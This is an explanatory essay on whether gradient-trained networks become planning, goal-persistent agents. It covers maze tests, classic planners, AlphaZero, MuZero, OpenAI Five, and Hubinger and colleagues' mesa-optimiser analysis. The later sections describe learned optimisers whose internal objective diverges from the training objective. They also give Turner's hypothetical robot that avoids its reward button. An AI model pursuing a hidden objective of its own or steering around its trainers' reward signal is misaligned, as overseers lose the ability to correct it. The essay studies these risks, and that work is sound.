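# Can Gradient Training Produce Agents That Pursue Goals over Long Chains of Reasoning?

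## What agent-like behaviour means and how it can be tested

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them to bring about some outcome. Examples include a chess program and a program that takes a bug report and edits the code until the bug is gone. There are two broad ways to build an agent. A programmer can hand-specify the goal, the procedure for comparing possible actions, and the loop that carries out the best one. Or the programmer can write a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights), choose a score for its behaviour, called the training objective, and use gradient descent to adjust the weights. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would make the score better or worse, shifts all the weights a little in the better direction, and repeats this many times.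 Nobody writes a goal or a plan into the network, and the dispute is over whether training can still produce something that works like a goal or a plan, and keeps working over tasks of hundreds or thousands of steps.

Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "agent-like", which can refer to at least three things. Long-task competence is the ability to finish tasks made of many steps that depend on one another. Internal planning is representing future actions or states and using them to choose the present action. Goal persistence is steering toward the same outcome after obstacles, distractions or changed circumstances. A system can easily have one of these without another. A machine that replays a memorised sequence of 500 moves finishes a long task without planning. A moth that keeps returning to a lamp after being brushed away is persistent, but it probably isn't planning either.

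Long-task competence, internal planning and goal persistence each need their own test. Researchers can test long-task competence by lengthening the task and seeing where success falls off, which is the idea behind the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR reports for language models. They can test for internal planning by looking inside the network for representations of actions it has not yet taken, and for goal persistence by changing the obstacles or the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that a good score on an ordinary task reflects capability more than goal-directedness. It measures goal-directedness by whether a model uses the abilities it has already shown on subtasks.

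### What the training objective counts

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, define a policy as a mapping from states to the probabilities of each possible action. A reward is a number that arrives after each action. An episode is one self-contained run, such as a game or a trip through a maze, after which everything resets. The quantity to maximise is usually the expected discounted return,

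$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps from now and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If every reward is 1 and $\gamma$ is below 1, the sum comes to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Hence the rule of thumb that rewards count over about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps: 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 at 0.999. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives an intuitive reading, in which the process has a chance of $1-\gamma$ of ending at every step, so that distant rewards count for less because the process may not last long enough to collect them.

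The rule does not set a sharp cutoff. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away still has 37% of the weight of an immediate one. Half of the total weight falls within about the first 69 steps, according to the formula $\ln 2 / \ln(1/\gamma)$ in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*.

The discount factor $\gamma$ alone can determine which policy is best. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a system chooses between a loop that gives rewards of 1 and then 0, and a loop that gives 0 and then 2. The first loop is better when $\gamma$ is below 0.5, and the second is better when it is above 0.5. A policy can also become best as $\gamma$ rises and then stop being best as it rises further. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of a branch with rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, for a return of $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$. That branch wins only at intermediate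 values of $\gamma$, because the gain is discounted to almost nothing when $\gamma$ is near 0 and the loss nearly cancels it when $\gamma$ is near 1.

Some papers, including *POMRL* (2022), call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the "effective planning horizon". This name can mislead readers interested in internal planning, because a system can achieve a high return with a horizon of 1,000 steps without planning at all, as the maze below shows.

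Learning from such a return requires solving the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky named in 1961. If a run through a maze takes 200 moves and the only reward comes at the exit, the learner has to work out which moves deserve credit for it. One common method, temporal-difference learning, estimates the return expected from each position. After every move, it adjusts the estimate for the position it just left toward the reward received plus $\gamma$ times the estimate for the new position. After the first success, only the position just before the exit has gained any value. In the simplest version of the method, value then spreads back toward the start by about one position per run. Once it reaches the start, the learner gets immediate feedback on its first move, even though the reward is still 200 moves away.

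A system trained on 200-step episodes may still pursue outcomes more than 200 steps away. The length of the episode limits what the objective counts, and gradient descent will keep any mechanism that scores well within that limit. "Move toward the green square" scores well if the exit is always green, and the rule has no time limit. In a maze that takes 2,000 steps, the same network may well keep moving toward green. Conversely, training on 10,000-step episodes may produce only wall-following, if that collects the reward. Sutton and Barto make a related point about animals. Experimenters divide a monkey's session into trials, but the monkey's predictions of reward need not stop at trial boundaries. They suggest this may be why, after extensive training, dopamine neurons respond less even to the earliest cue in a trial, since events before the trial have begun to predict that cue.

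### A maze with a moved wall

Take a maze of nine cells with no inner walls.

```
1 2 3
4 5 6
7 8 9
```

Cell 9 is the exit and pays 1. All other moves pay nothing. Now build two systems to walk it.

One is a table of reflexes with eight rows, one for each cell except the exit. For example, the action is right in cells 7, 8 and 5, and down in cell 6. Each row is a heuristic, a rule that maps a situation to a good action (or to an estimate of how good the situation is) without searching through consequences.

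The other is a planner. It has a world model that predicts the next cell for each cell and move. It uses this model to follow candidate sequences of moves, then takes the first step of the shortest one that ends at 9. The term "world model" is used loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also apply it to video generators and learned simulators. The sense that matters for planning is the narrower one in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), where a world model is an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

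If both systems break ties in the same way, they take identical paths from all eight starting cells. The table also takes later rewards into account. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best available return is 1 from cell 8, 0.9 from cell 7 and 0.81 from cell 4. If the table stores such numbers for every move, the system can pick the best long-run action by looking up the largest one. Sutton and Barto describe action values of this kind as a cache of search results. Learning has already built later rewards into these values, so the system does not need to look ahead while it walks.

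More training mazes wouldn't help an observer distinguish the planner from a lookup table, because for any finite set of mazes, some table reproduces every move the planner makes. For 50 floor plans on the same nine cells, a table of 400 rows is enough.

If we now put a wall between cells 8 and 9, switch learning off, and start both systems in cell 7, the system that follows the table moves right to cell 8 and then repeatedly runs into the wall. Once its model includes the wall, the planner takes a four-step route through cells 5 and 6, so the two systems behave differently by the second move.

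The test works only if the planner's model has been updated, since a planner with an old map hits the wall too. Learning also has to be off, or the test has to count only the first attempt, because a table that keeps learning will eventually correct itself. Much of the evidence from animals is weaker than it looks because it doesn't rule out this kind of learning. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* points out that in a number of studies where animals took the best detour, they had already met the blockade from their usual starting point. They could have relearned the route from direct experience.

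Some mechanisms fall between a fixed table and a tree search. A "successor representation", for example, stores which places tend to follow each place, which gives a predictive map without a tree search. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* compared people, rats and simulated agents in a maze with a hidden goal and frequently changing barriers. The paths of both species most resembled those of successor-representation agents, though the human paths also shared features with those of tree-search planners. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* reports that model-based planning fitted people's behaviour better than a model-free method did in a different maze, whose one-way doors changed direction at random. So a system that gets round the moved wall on its first attempt is not using the old fixed table, but it could be using any of several mechanisms other than tree search.

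Changing the goal works as a test in the same way. Sutton and Barto recount a 1982 experiment in which the psychologist Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. One group made 100 rewarded presses and the other 500. Adams then made the pellets unattractive by pairing them with a nausea-inducing drug, and let the rats press the lever again, this time without releasing any pellets. The 100-press rats pressed far less, while the 500-press rats pressed about as much as before. Both groups had learned to press the lever for the same food, and only changing the goal revealed that more training had, in this case, made the behaviour less goal-directed.

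### The same tests on a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried versions of all three tests on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model (a network first trained to predict text). The model received each maze as a grid of symbols, reasoned in writing, and moved one step at a time. It made optimal moves 97.3% of the time on 7×7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15×15 grids.

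To look for plans, Arghal and colleagues trained a small decoder to predict the next ten moves at once from the network's internal activity. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activity recorded before the written reasoning, and 66.5% of the time using activity recorded after it. It got the first five moves all correct at most 7.3% of the time, using activity from before the reasoning, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. But routes through a maze tend to contain straight runs, so a decoder could beat random guessing just by learning which sequences are common. The network also may not use the information that the decoder can read. When the researchers edited the internal activity as if the agent or the goal were somewhere else, the choice of action changed only if they edited every layer together. These results are decent evidence that the network represents some upcoming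 moves, but rather weak evidence that it uses those representations to choose its actions.

To test persistence, the researchers added a key to the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This is a fairly gentle test of persistence, since the key was on the grid from the start and nothing changed midway. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) applied a harder test to language models that had to maximise profit in a simulated stock market. Recent models mostly held to the goal under pressure to abandon it, but they often drifted when their context already contained the actions of a weaker agent that had drifted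 from the goal. Because a model may withstand some kinds of disturbance but not others, a claim of goal persistence should specify what the experimenters disturbed.

Failures are also hard to interpret. Arghal and colleagues also decoded the network's apparent picture of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded one. Many of the mistakes may therefore come from an inaccurate picture of the grid, which would make them weak evidence about whether the model was pursuing the goal.

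### Heuristics and planners

The distinction between a collection of heuristics and an agent is less sharp than the maze suggests, because ordinary planners also use heuristics. Sutton and Barto describe heuristic search as growing a tree of possibilities to some depth and then applying a heuristic estimate at the tips, because searching to the end would take too long. They also see no reason why one agent couldn't use both stored values and a model.

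The line blurs from the other side too, when a policy has to serve many goals. Richens and colleagues consider agents that can take on any goal made of up to $n$ subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences, and that succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. They prove that anyone with access to such an agent's policy can recover a world model from it. The method is to pose either-or goals and watch which branch the agent goes for. Each choice carries information about which branch is likelier to succeed, and enough choices pin down the environment's transition probabilities. For a transition with true probability $P$, the error is at most

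$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $P = 0.5$ and a perfect agent, the error bound falls to 0.1 when goals have 51 subgoals. For an agent that succeeds half as often as the best one, reaching the same bound takes 101 subgoals. There is no such guarantee for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues construct one that is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so no one can infer those probabilities from its policy. The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond that case.

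The theorem establishes that the policy encodes a model, but Richens and colleagues state explicitly that it doesn't show the agent using the model to plan. The theorem would also apply to a policy stored as a gigantic table with a row for every combination of goal, history and cell. That table would contain an accurate map of the nine-cell maze, spread over its rows, but an agent following it would still walk into the moved wall.

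The table has no rules that use the map. Suppose a network can write to an internal scratchpad as well as move, and has learned a few more heuristics. When it considers a move, it notes the cell the move leads to. If a wall is in the way, it crosses the move out and considers another. If the noted cell is the exit, it makes the first move on the list. Otherwise, it considers moves from that cell. Each rule only maps a situation, including the contents of the scratchpad, to a next action, as "in 8 go right" does, but running the rules one after another amounts to a search that finds a way round the wall. Researchers call a trained network that works like this a learned optimiser, or "mesa-optimiser". A large enough set of heuristics may include heuristics for planning, and there is training pressure towards them whenever they score better than another few hundred rows of table.

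## Agents written by hand and agents half learned, up to 2019

Programmers wrote the planning procedure in the first planning programs by hand, so there was no question whether those programs really planned. A classic example is STRIPS, which researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built for Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes the world as a set of logical statements and each action as an operator with preconditions and effects. The preconditions must be true before the robot can take the action. The effects are an "add list" of statements that become true and a "delete list" of statements that stop being true.

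Two simplified operators are enough for a small problem:

```
goto(x, y)
  needs:    robot at x
  deletes:  robot at x
  adds:     robot at y

push(box, x, y)
  needs:    box at x, robot at x
  deletes:  box at x, robot at x
  adds:     box at y, robot at y
```

Suppose the robot is at a, the box is at b, and the goal is to have the box at c. STRIPS looks for an operator that removes the difference between the present state and the goal, because trying every operator in every situation would soon produce an enormous tree of possibilities. Only `push` adds "box at c". Pushing from b requires both the box and the robot to be at b, and the robot isn't there yet. `goto(a, b)` adds the missing statement, and its precondition already holds. So the plan is to go to b and push the box to c.

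The walls and the other boxes don't appear in either operator. An earlier planner by Cordell Green needed logical rules for everything an action left unchanged, and it might have to prove after every move that a box was still where it had been. This is called the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes avoided it by assuming that anything not in the two lists stays the same.

A planner also has to decide which possibilities to explore first. The A* algorithm, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) introduced in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, ranks each candidate state $n$ by

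$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to $n$, and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the remaining cost to the goal. The algorithm always expands the candidate with the lowest $f$, which means that it adds that state's neighbours to the list. For road trips, Hart and colleagues suggest using the straight-line distance as $h$. They prove that if $h$ is never higher than the true remaining cost, A* finds a cheapest route.

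This example uses the nine-cell maze from the previous section, with the wall between cells 8 and 9, and starts in cell 7. Let $h$ be the number of moves to cell 9 if there were no walls. Ties go to the smaller $h$.

| Cell expanded | New candidates, with $g + h = f$ |
|---|---|
| 7 | 8 (1 + 1 = 2), 4 (1 + 3 = 4) |
| 8 | 5 (2 + 2 = 4) |
| 5 | 6 (3 + 1 = 4), 2 (3 + 3 = 6) |
| 6 | 9 (4 + 0 = 4), 3 (4 + 2 = 6) |

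A* tries the blocked direct route first, then finds the four-move route through 5 and 6 after expanding four cells. With $h = 0$ everywhere, it would expand seven cells before reaching the exit. It expands fewer cells here only because a person put a fact about mazes into $h$.

### When the operator list is incomplete

If a cup is on top of the box, the push moves it to c too, but neither of the operator's lists includes cups, so the world model still has the cup at b. If there is a locked door between b and c, the result depends on the preconditions of `push`. If they include an open door and no operator opens doors, the search can't find a plan however long it runs. If they don't include doors, the search finds a plan that drives the robot into the locked one. More computing power doesn't help in either case, because the search only explores the world that the operators describe.

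*STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) lists the assumptions behind this kind of planning: one action happens at a time, actions are effectively instantaneous, and nothing changes except through the planned actions. Shakey's surroundings often ended up in a different state from the one the planner had predicted. The team therefore wrote an execution monitor, which computed the conditions that had to hold at each point for the rest of the plan to work.

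In the box example, the monitor first checks whether the box is at c. If it is, the robot stops. Otherwise, if the robot and the box are both at b, the robot pushes the box. If the robot is at a and the box is at b, the robot goes to b. If none of these conditions holds, perhaps because somebody has moved the box to d, the planner makes a new plan. The robot can therefore skip steps that have become unnecessary and retry steps that have failed. This goal persistence takes only a few lines of explicit code, but it handles only disturbances that the statements can express and the sensors report correctly. Fikes and Nilsson note that the monitor made no allowance for sensor error.

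Later designs made goal management a larger part of the program. Soar, a "cognitive architecture" that dates from the early 1980s, is meant to support coherent and purposeful behaviour across many tasks, according to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022). When Soar's rules don't determine what to do next, it reaches an "impasse" and opens a subgoal to resolve it. According to *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, a process called chunking then summarises the work done in the subgoal as a new rule, which Soar can apply in similar situations without repeating the search. STRIPS, another hand-written agent, had gained a comparable ability to reuse its planning when Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) extended it to generalise a successful plan and save it as a single "macro action".

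Belief-desire-intention designs, which draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on intention, separately store what the agent believes, the outcomes it might pursue, and the outcomes it has committed to. A programmer also has to write the rule for dropping a commitment, typically only when the agent believes that it has succeeded or that success is impossible. The agent needs to reconsider often enough to drop goals that no longer make sense, but not so often that it never finishes anything.

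### Learned evaluation inside a written search

Hand-made estimates worked well enough in chess. In Go, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no one found successful heuristics, so programs had to learn them from data or from playing against themselves. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) and its successor AlphaZero, which also played chess and the Japanese game shogi, learned by self-play. Their neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. This estimate has a similar role to $h$ in A*. Monte Carlo tree search, the procedure that uses these outputs, is hand-written code.

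For each position $s$ and move $a$, the search records the number of times it has tried the move, $N(s,a)$, and the average value of the positions that followed, $Q(s,a)$. The network supplies the prior probability $P(s,a)$. The search then follows the move that maximises

$$Q(s,a) + P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\left(1.25 + \ln\frac{\sum_b N(s,b) + 19653}{19652}\right)$$

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula in this form, with AlphaZero's constants for board games. The expression in large brackets rises only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over a search of 800 simulations. The rest of the formula balances moves that have done well against moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

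Suppose the search has tried move A 80 times and move B 20 times. A has an average value of 0.60 and a prior of 0.7, while B has an average value of 0.55 and a prior of 0.3. A scores about 0.71 and B about 0.73, so the search tries B next, even though A has the higher average value and prior.

Each simulation follows this rule down the tree until it reaches a position the network hasn't evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the search updates the averages for every move on the way there. After 800 simulations, the program picks its real move according to the visit counts. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the visit counts and its value estimate matches the result of the game. In effect, the network learns to predict immediately what the search took 800 simulations to work out, which makes the next search stronger. This resembles Soar's chunking,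 except that it uses gradient descent instead of writing rules.

The hand-written search in AlphaGo Zero made the system much stronger even after the network had learned from it. In their 2017 *Nature* paper, David Silver and colleagues rated the complete system at 5,185 Elo and the raw network, which played without any lookahead, at 3,055. A gap of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, so a gap of 2,130 would mean odds of about 200,000 to 1. That figure should not be taken literally, because such ratings link the two players partly through opponents of intermediate strength. The raw network still came close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the earlier program that had used search to beat the European champion, which shows that gradient descent had put a great deal of Go knowledge into a single pass through the network.

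Better evaluation can also replace some of the search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero outplayed the conventional chess program Stockfish in their matches, although AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million.

### What MuZero learned for itself

AlphaZero still had the equivalent of a perfect operator list. According to Schrittwieser and colleagues, its search used the written rules of the game for three things: working out the position after a move, listing the legal moves in each position, and recognising when the game was over. Their system, MuZero, used a learned model for all three instead.

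The model has three parts. The first converts past observations into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third predicts the best move and the long-run value from any hidden state. Training runs the model forward for five imagined steps and compares its predictions with the moves chosen by the search and the game's actual rewards and results. The hidden state only has to lead to accurate predictions of rewards, moves and values, so it need not represent the board in any recognisable way.

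MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its learned model also worked well in Go searches about 100 times longer than those used in training. The programmers still supplied the tree search, the selection rule, the number of simulations and a check for legal moves in the actual position. MuZero plans internally in the full sense, but it does so with a search that people wrote, which uses a model and evaluations learned by gradient descent.

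Learning the rules is a disadvantage when they change. If a programmer alters a rule of chess in AlphaZero's simulator, the search will follow the new rule at once, although the learned evaluations may be out of date. MuZero would have to learn the new rule from further play.

The results on 57 Atari video games were more mixed, and they show that building a planner into an agent doesn't guarantee that it will pursue distant outcomes. MuZero's median score was 2,041% on a scale where 100% is a human tester's score, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier system, which used no model or search. But MuZero scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the human score was 4,753. A player of that game has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. MuZero probably failed because it hadn't learned in training where reward could be found, so its search couldn't guide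 it there.

Longer searches also helped much less in Atari than in Go, and gains stopped after about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Atari well even when it chose moves directly from the network, and they suggest that the network had internalised the benefits of search. Good performance alone doesn't show whether the network had learned a search of its own or just a very good set of heuristics.

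### A 20,000-step game without tree search

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes its policy network, which had about 159 million weights and turned the history of observations directly into action probabilities. The system acted on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game, whereas a chess game usually lasts about 80 moves and a Go game about 150.

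Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9993$, which gives a horizon of about three minutes of game time, and continued its training with other values of $\gamma$. Longer horizons produced higher win rates against the starting agent, with diminishing gains, up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. A 12-minute horizon corresponds to a $\gamma$ of about 0.9998 and covers about 5,400 steps, or roughly a quarter of a game.

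This worked even though training passed gradients back through only 16 steps at a time, about two seconds of play. The network had a second output that estimated the return still to come, which solved much of the credit assignment problem. If an action led to a better situation than estimated, training made that action more likely. As with temporal-difference learning in the maze, an early move could get feedback long before the game ended.

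OpenAI Five's designers also made credit assignment easier by using their knowledge of the game to add reward signals for events other than winning, such as collecting resources and heroes dying. They report that these signals were important for successful training. Hand-written scripts decided the order in which heroes bought items and controlled the courier that delivered them. The game included only 17 of the 117 heroes. OpenAI Five therefore contained plenty of hand-written knowledge about Dota, even though it had no hand-written search.

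OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or roughly $7 \times 10^{22}$ operations. In April 2019, it beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Excluding those games, its win rate was 99.0%.

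These results are strong evidence of competence at long tasks but much weaker evidence of internal planning, because a policy can earn high returns over thousands of steps by following good heuristics, as the reflex table did in the maze. The evidence for goal persistence has the same problem. Early versions of OpenAI Five pushed for large fights and had no way to recover if they fell behind. Later versions avoided fights and gathered resources when they were losing. This change is consistent with keeping a goal while changing the means, but also with having separate heuristics for winning and losing positions.

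Comparing MuZero with OpenAI Five can't show how much a written search is worth, because they played different games. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested this more directly on the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*. They kept the network size and the amount of training the same, but replaced MuZero's training objective with one that used no search. The resulting agent learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. They conjecture that the search gives the network better targets to learn from. If so, a written search may be useful for training even where the trained network can later play well without it.

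### "The Bitter Lesson" and the reply

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) concludes from this sort of history that general methods able to use more computation work far better in the long run than the alternatives. Researchers keep building their knowledge of a problem into their systems, he argues, because it helps in the short term. But as computation gets cheaper, this knowledge stops helping or even gets in the way, and a simpler method that can use the extra computation works better.

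Sutton's most relevant examples here are chess and Go, though he also cites speech recognition and computer vision. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed many chess researchers who had tried to exploit the game's special structure. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later, with learning by self-play added to the search. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale arbitrarily with computation.

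The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week. In *A Better Lesson*, he argues that the human contribution has moved rather than disappeared. People designed the structure of convolutional networks, which were behind many successes in image recognition, so that they could recognise an object anywhere in the picture. People also design the training procedure and label the data. Brooks thinks a fair comparison should count the total cost of a solution, including this human work, the computing budget and the electricity.

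OpenAI Five partly supports both Sutton and Brooks. Its makers attribute its success mainly to scaling up existing methods, as Sutton would expect. But they also modified the system more than twenty times during training as the game and their own code changed. When they later trained a new agent from scratch on the final setup, it used about 20% of the computation and beat the original in over 98% of games. That setup came from ten months of trial and error, the kind of human effort that Brooks wants to count.

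The disagreement over convolution is smaller than it looks, because Sutton accepts that modern vision networks use convolution and certain kinds of invariance. He objects to building in detailed knowledge of a subject, and writes that researchers should instead build in "meta-methods" that can find and capture the world's complexity.

Sutton's essay is consistent with seeing tree search either as one of these meta-methods or as another human idea about how to think. He compares general methods with built-in knowledge of a particular domain, and a search can be general whether a programmer writes it or gradient descent finds it. Someone who wants to write the search by hand can point out that Sutton counts search among the methods that won, and that the programs in his chess and Go examples had hand-written searches. Someone who wants training to produce the search can reply that AlphaZero's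 selection rule, with its constants and its 800 simulations, is a human design, and that learning could eventually find a better one.

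## The prediction that training could produce a planner, 2019 to 2023

People wrote AlphaZero's search, and training only improved the evaluations it used. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when gradient descent would build a search inside a network that no one had written. They expected this to happen mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. They argued from theory because they thought producing an example at the time would probably require an artificial set-up.

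Hubinger's group defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, policies or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. In the nine-cell maze, the planner is an optimiser and the table of reflexes isn't, even though they take the same paths. The group coined the word "mesa-optimiser" for a trained network that meets this definition.

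A learned optimiser has an objective of its own, which may differ from the training objective. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, a system gets a reward for reaching a door, and all the doors in its training mazes happen to be red. A network that searches for routes to doors would earn the same reward as one that searches for routes to red things, so training can't favour either one. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the first network would go to a door and the second to the furniture. This kind of failure is worrying because the second network would still be good at finding its way around.

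Hubinger and colleagues assume that a network with an internal search will have a coherent goal, but they note that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. So finding that a network plans internally wouldn't show that it keeps pursuing a goal. A network might search for a route whenever it is shown a maze, but stop pursuing the exit as soon as the maze is out of view.

### When search is worth learning

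The paper's main argument is that search becomes more useful as tasks become more varied. Simple rules are enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe, so a network doesn't need search for that game. If most situations are new, however, heuristics have to cover all of them in advance, while a search only has to solve the current one.

Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a small mathematical model. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates, so that picking one policy out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. Suppose that an environment contains $N$ kinds of situation and that each requires a completely different policy. Training has $P$ bits to spend. It costs $f(x)$ of them to build a search that contributes $x$ bits whenever the network runs, and the rest go into tuning heuristics. The $N$ situations have to share the tuning, but every situation gets the full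 benefit of the search. The model assumes that training settles on the amount of search that gives each situation the most bits in total:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x \qquad \text{subject to } f(x) \le P$$

The paper doesn't specify $f$. As an illustration, let $P = 100$ and $f(x) = x^2/4$, so that each extra bit of search uses more of the budget than the last. A small increase in search takes $x/2$ bits from the tuning budget per bit added, or $x/(2N)$ bits from each situation. The gain and the loss balance at $x = 2N$, up to a limit of $x = 20$, where search uses the whole budget.

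| Situations, $N$ | Best $x$ | Cost, $f(x)$ | Bits per situation | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 52 | 50 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 1 |

Search contributes little of the useful work when there are two situations, but nearly all of it when there are 100. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution. Plants follow fairly simple policies that evolution tuned directly, while animals with nervous systems can work out what to do in circumstances their ancestors never met.

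The result depends heavily on the shape of $f$. In the illustration, a tiny amount of search takes almost no bits to learn, so learning a little always helps. But half of a search algorithm may be useless. Suppose the first 30 bits go into parts that do nothing until all of them are in place, so that $f(x) = 30 + x^2/4$ for any $x$ above zero. The best amount of search is then zero for up to five situations and jumps to 12 bits at six.

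Gradient descent might not produce a network that searches well, even where such a network would score better, because it needs most of its small steps to improve the score. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem "reachability". Some setting of the weights may give such a network, but every path to it might run through networks that score worse than the current one.

The definition of $N$ is also a weak point, as the paper acknowledges. Real tasks rarely require completely different policies. Fifty floor plans of the same small maze share a lot of structure, and a rule such as "head for the exit and follow the wall when blocked" would work in many of them. The effective $N$ could therefore be much smaller than the number of tasks. The paper's model gives a reason to expect more learned search as tasks become more varied, but it can't predict how much variety is enough, because the paper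 doesn't measure $f$ or $N$ for a real network.

### Simplicity, speed and memory

Search can also be a compact way to store a complicated policy. A route through a maze with 10,000 three-way choices takes about 2 kilobytes to write down, while a program that can solve any maze fits in a few hundred bytes. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that if training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a general maze-solver even when the training environment contains only one maze.

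A penalty on running time has the opposite effect. Search repeats its work every time the system runs, so the penalty favours systems whose heuristics were worked out during training. The paper offers a conjecture, which it labels speculative, that the smallest or shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem can never be a learned optimiser.

The architecture determines which of these pressures can have any effect. A table that learns a separate output for each input can't become an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues think networks with memory are better candidates, because a network that saves intermediate results can continue a search over many steps. Size has mixed effects, because a larger network can represent more algorithms, including searches, but a smaller one is under more pressure to compress.

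The simplicity argument doesn't show that the networks gradient descent tends to find are the ones that implement short programs. A search program can be short because it runs the same few lines in a loop. Many networks have a fixed number of layers and no loop, so they might need a separate copy of the routine in each layer, and the search would no longer be compact. Networks seem to fit simple functions more readily than complicated ones, but "simple" in that sense may have little to do with program length. Experiments were needed to determine whether a search with a goal is simpler for a real network than a large collection of heuristics.

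In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the same analysis, Hubinger and colleagues add that writing search into a system by hand may reduce the benefit of learning it. If AlphaZero's tree search already looks ahead, its network benefits less from learning to do so. This would give people who design agents by hand a safety argument as well as a performance argument, since they can inspect a search they wrote.

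But the written search could plausibly encourage the network to learn to search. AlphaZero's network learns to predict the results of its own searches, and one way to predict the result of a search is to do some searching. A fair test would train similar networks with and without the written search and check both for internal lookahead. The 2019 analysis didn't include such a test.

Hubinger and colleagues also expected that training a network to predict people would make it more likely to learn search. People plan, so a network that predicts their behaviour well may need a way to plan, which it could then use for its own choices. They noted that this could apply to tasks that don't explicitly involve people, as long as people generated the training data.

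### Rewards, habits and shards

According to a rival account, training produces many heuristics that activate in particular circumstances, and no single goal governs them all.

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, starts from the fact that reward is a number the training algorithm uses to change a network's weights. The network need not represent reward or have it as a goal. Turner clarified in a 2023 note that his argument concerns policy-gradient methods without a world model, which reinforce actions that turn out better than expected, as OpenAI Five's training did.

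In one example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. When the rewards arrive, the robot's network has been processing the rubbish and the bin, so training strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, pick it up", but no rules about the button. Turner therefore expects the robot to keep collecting rubbish even after it has learned how the button works. A clever enough robot might avoid the button, because pressing it would reinforce button-pressing and leave more rubbish on the floor.

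One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should eventually produce systems that aim at reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for the spread of genes, but people don't generally make that their aim. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If a system is rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is the only red object there, training can't favour systems that seek reward over systems that go to the exit or to red things.

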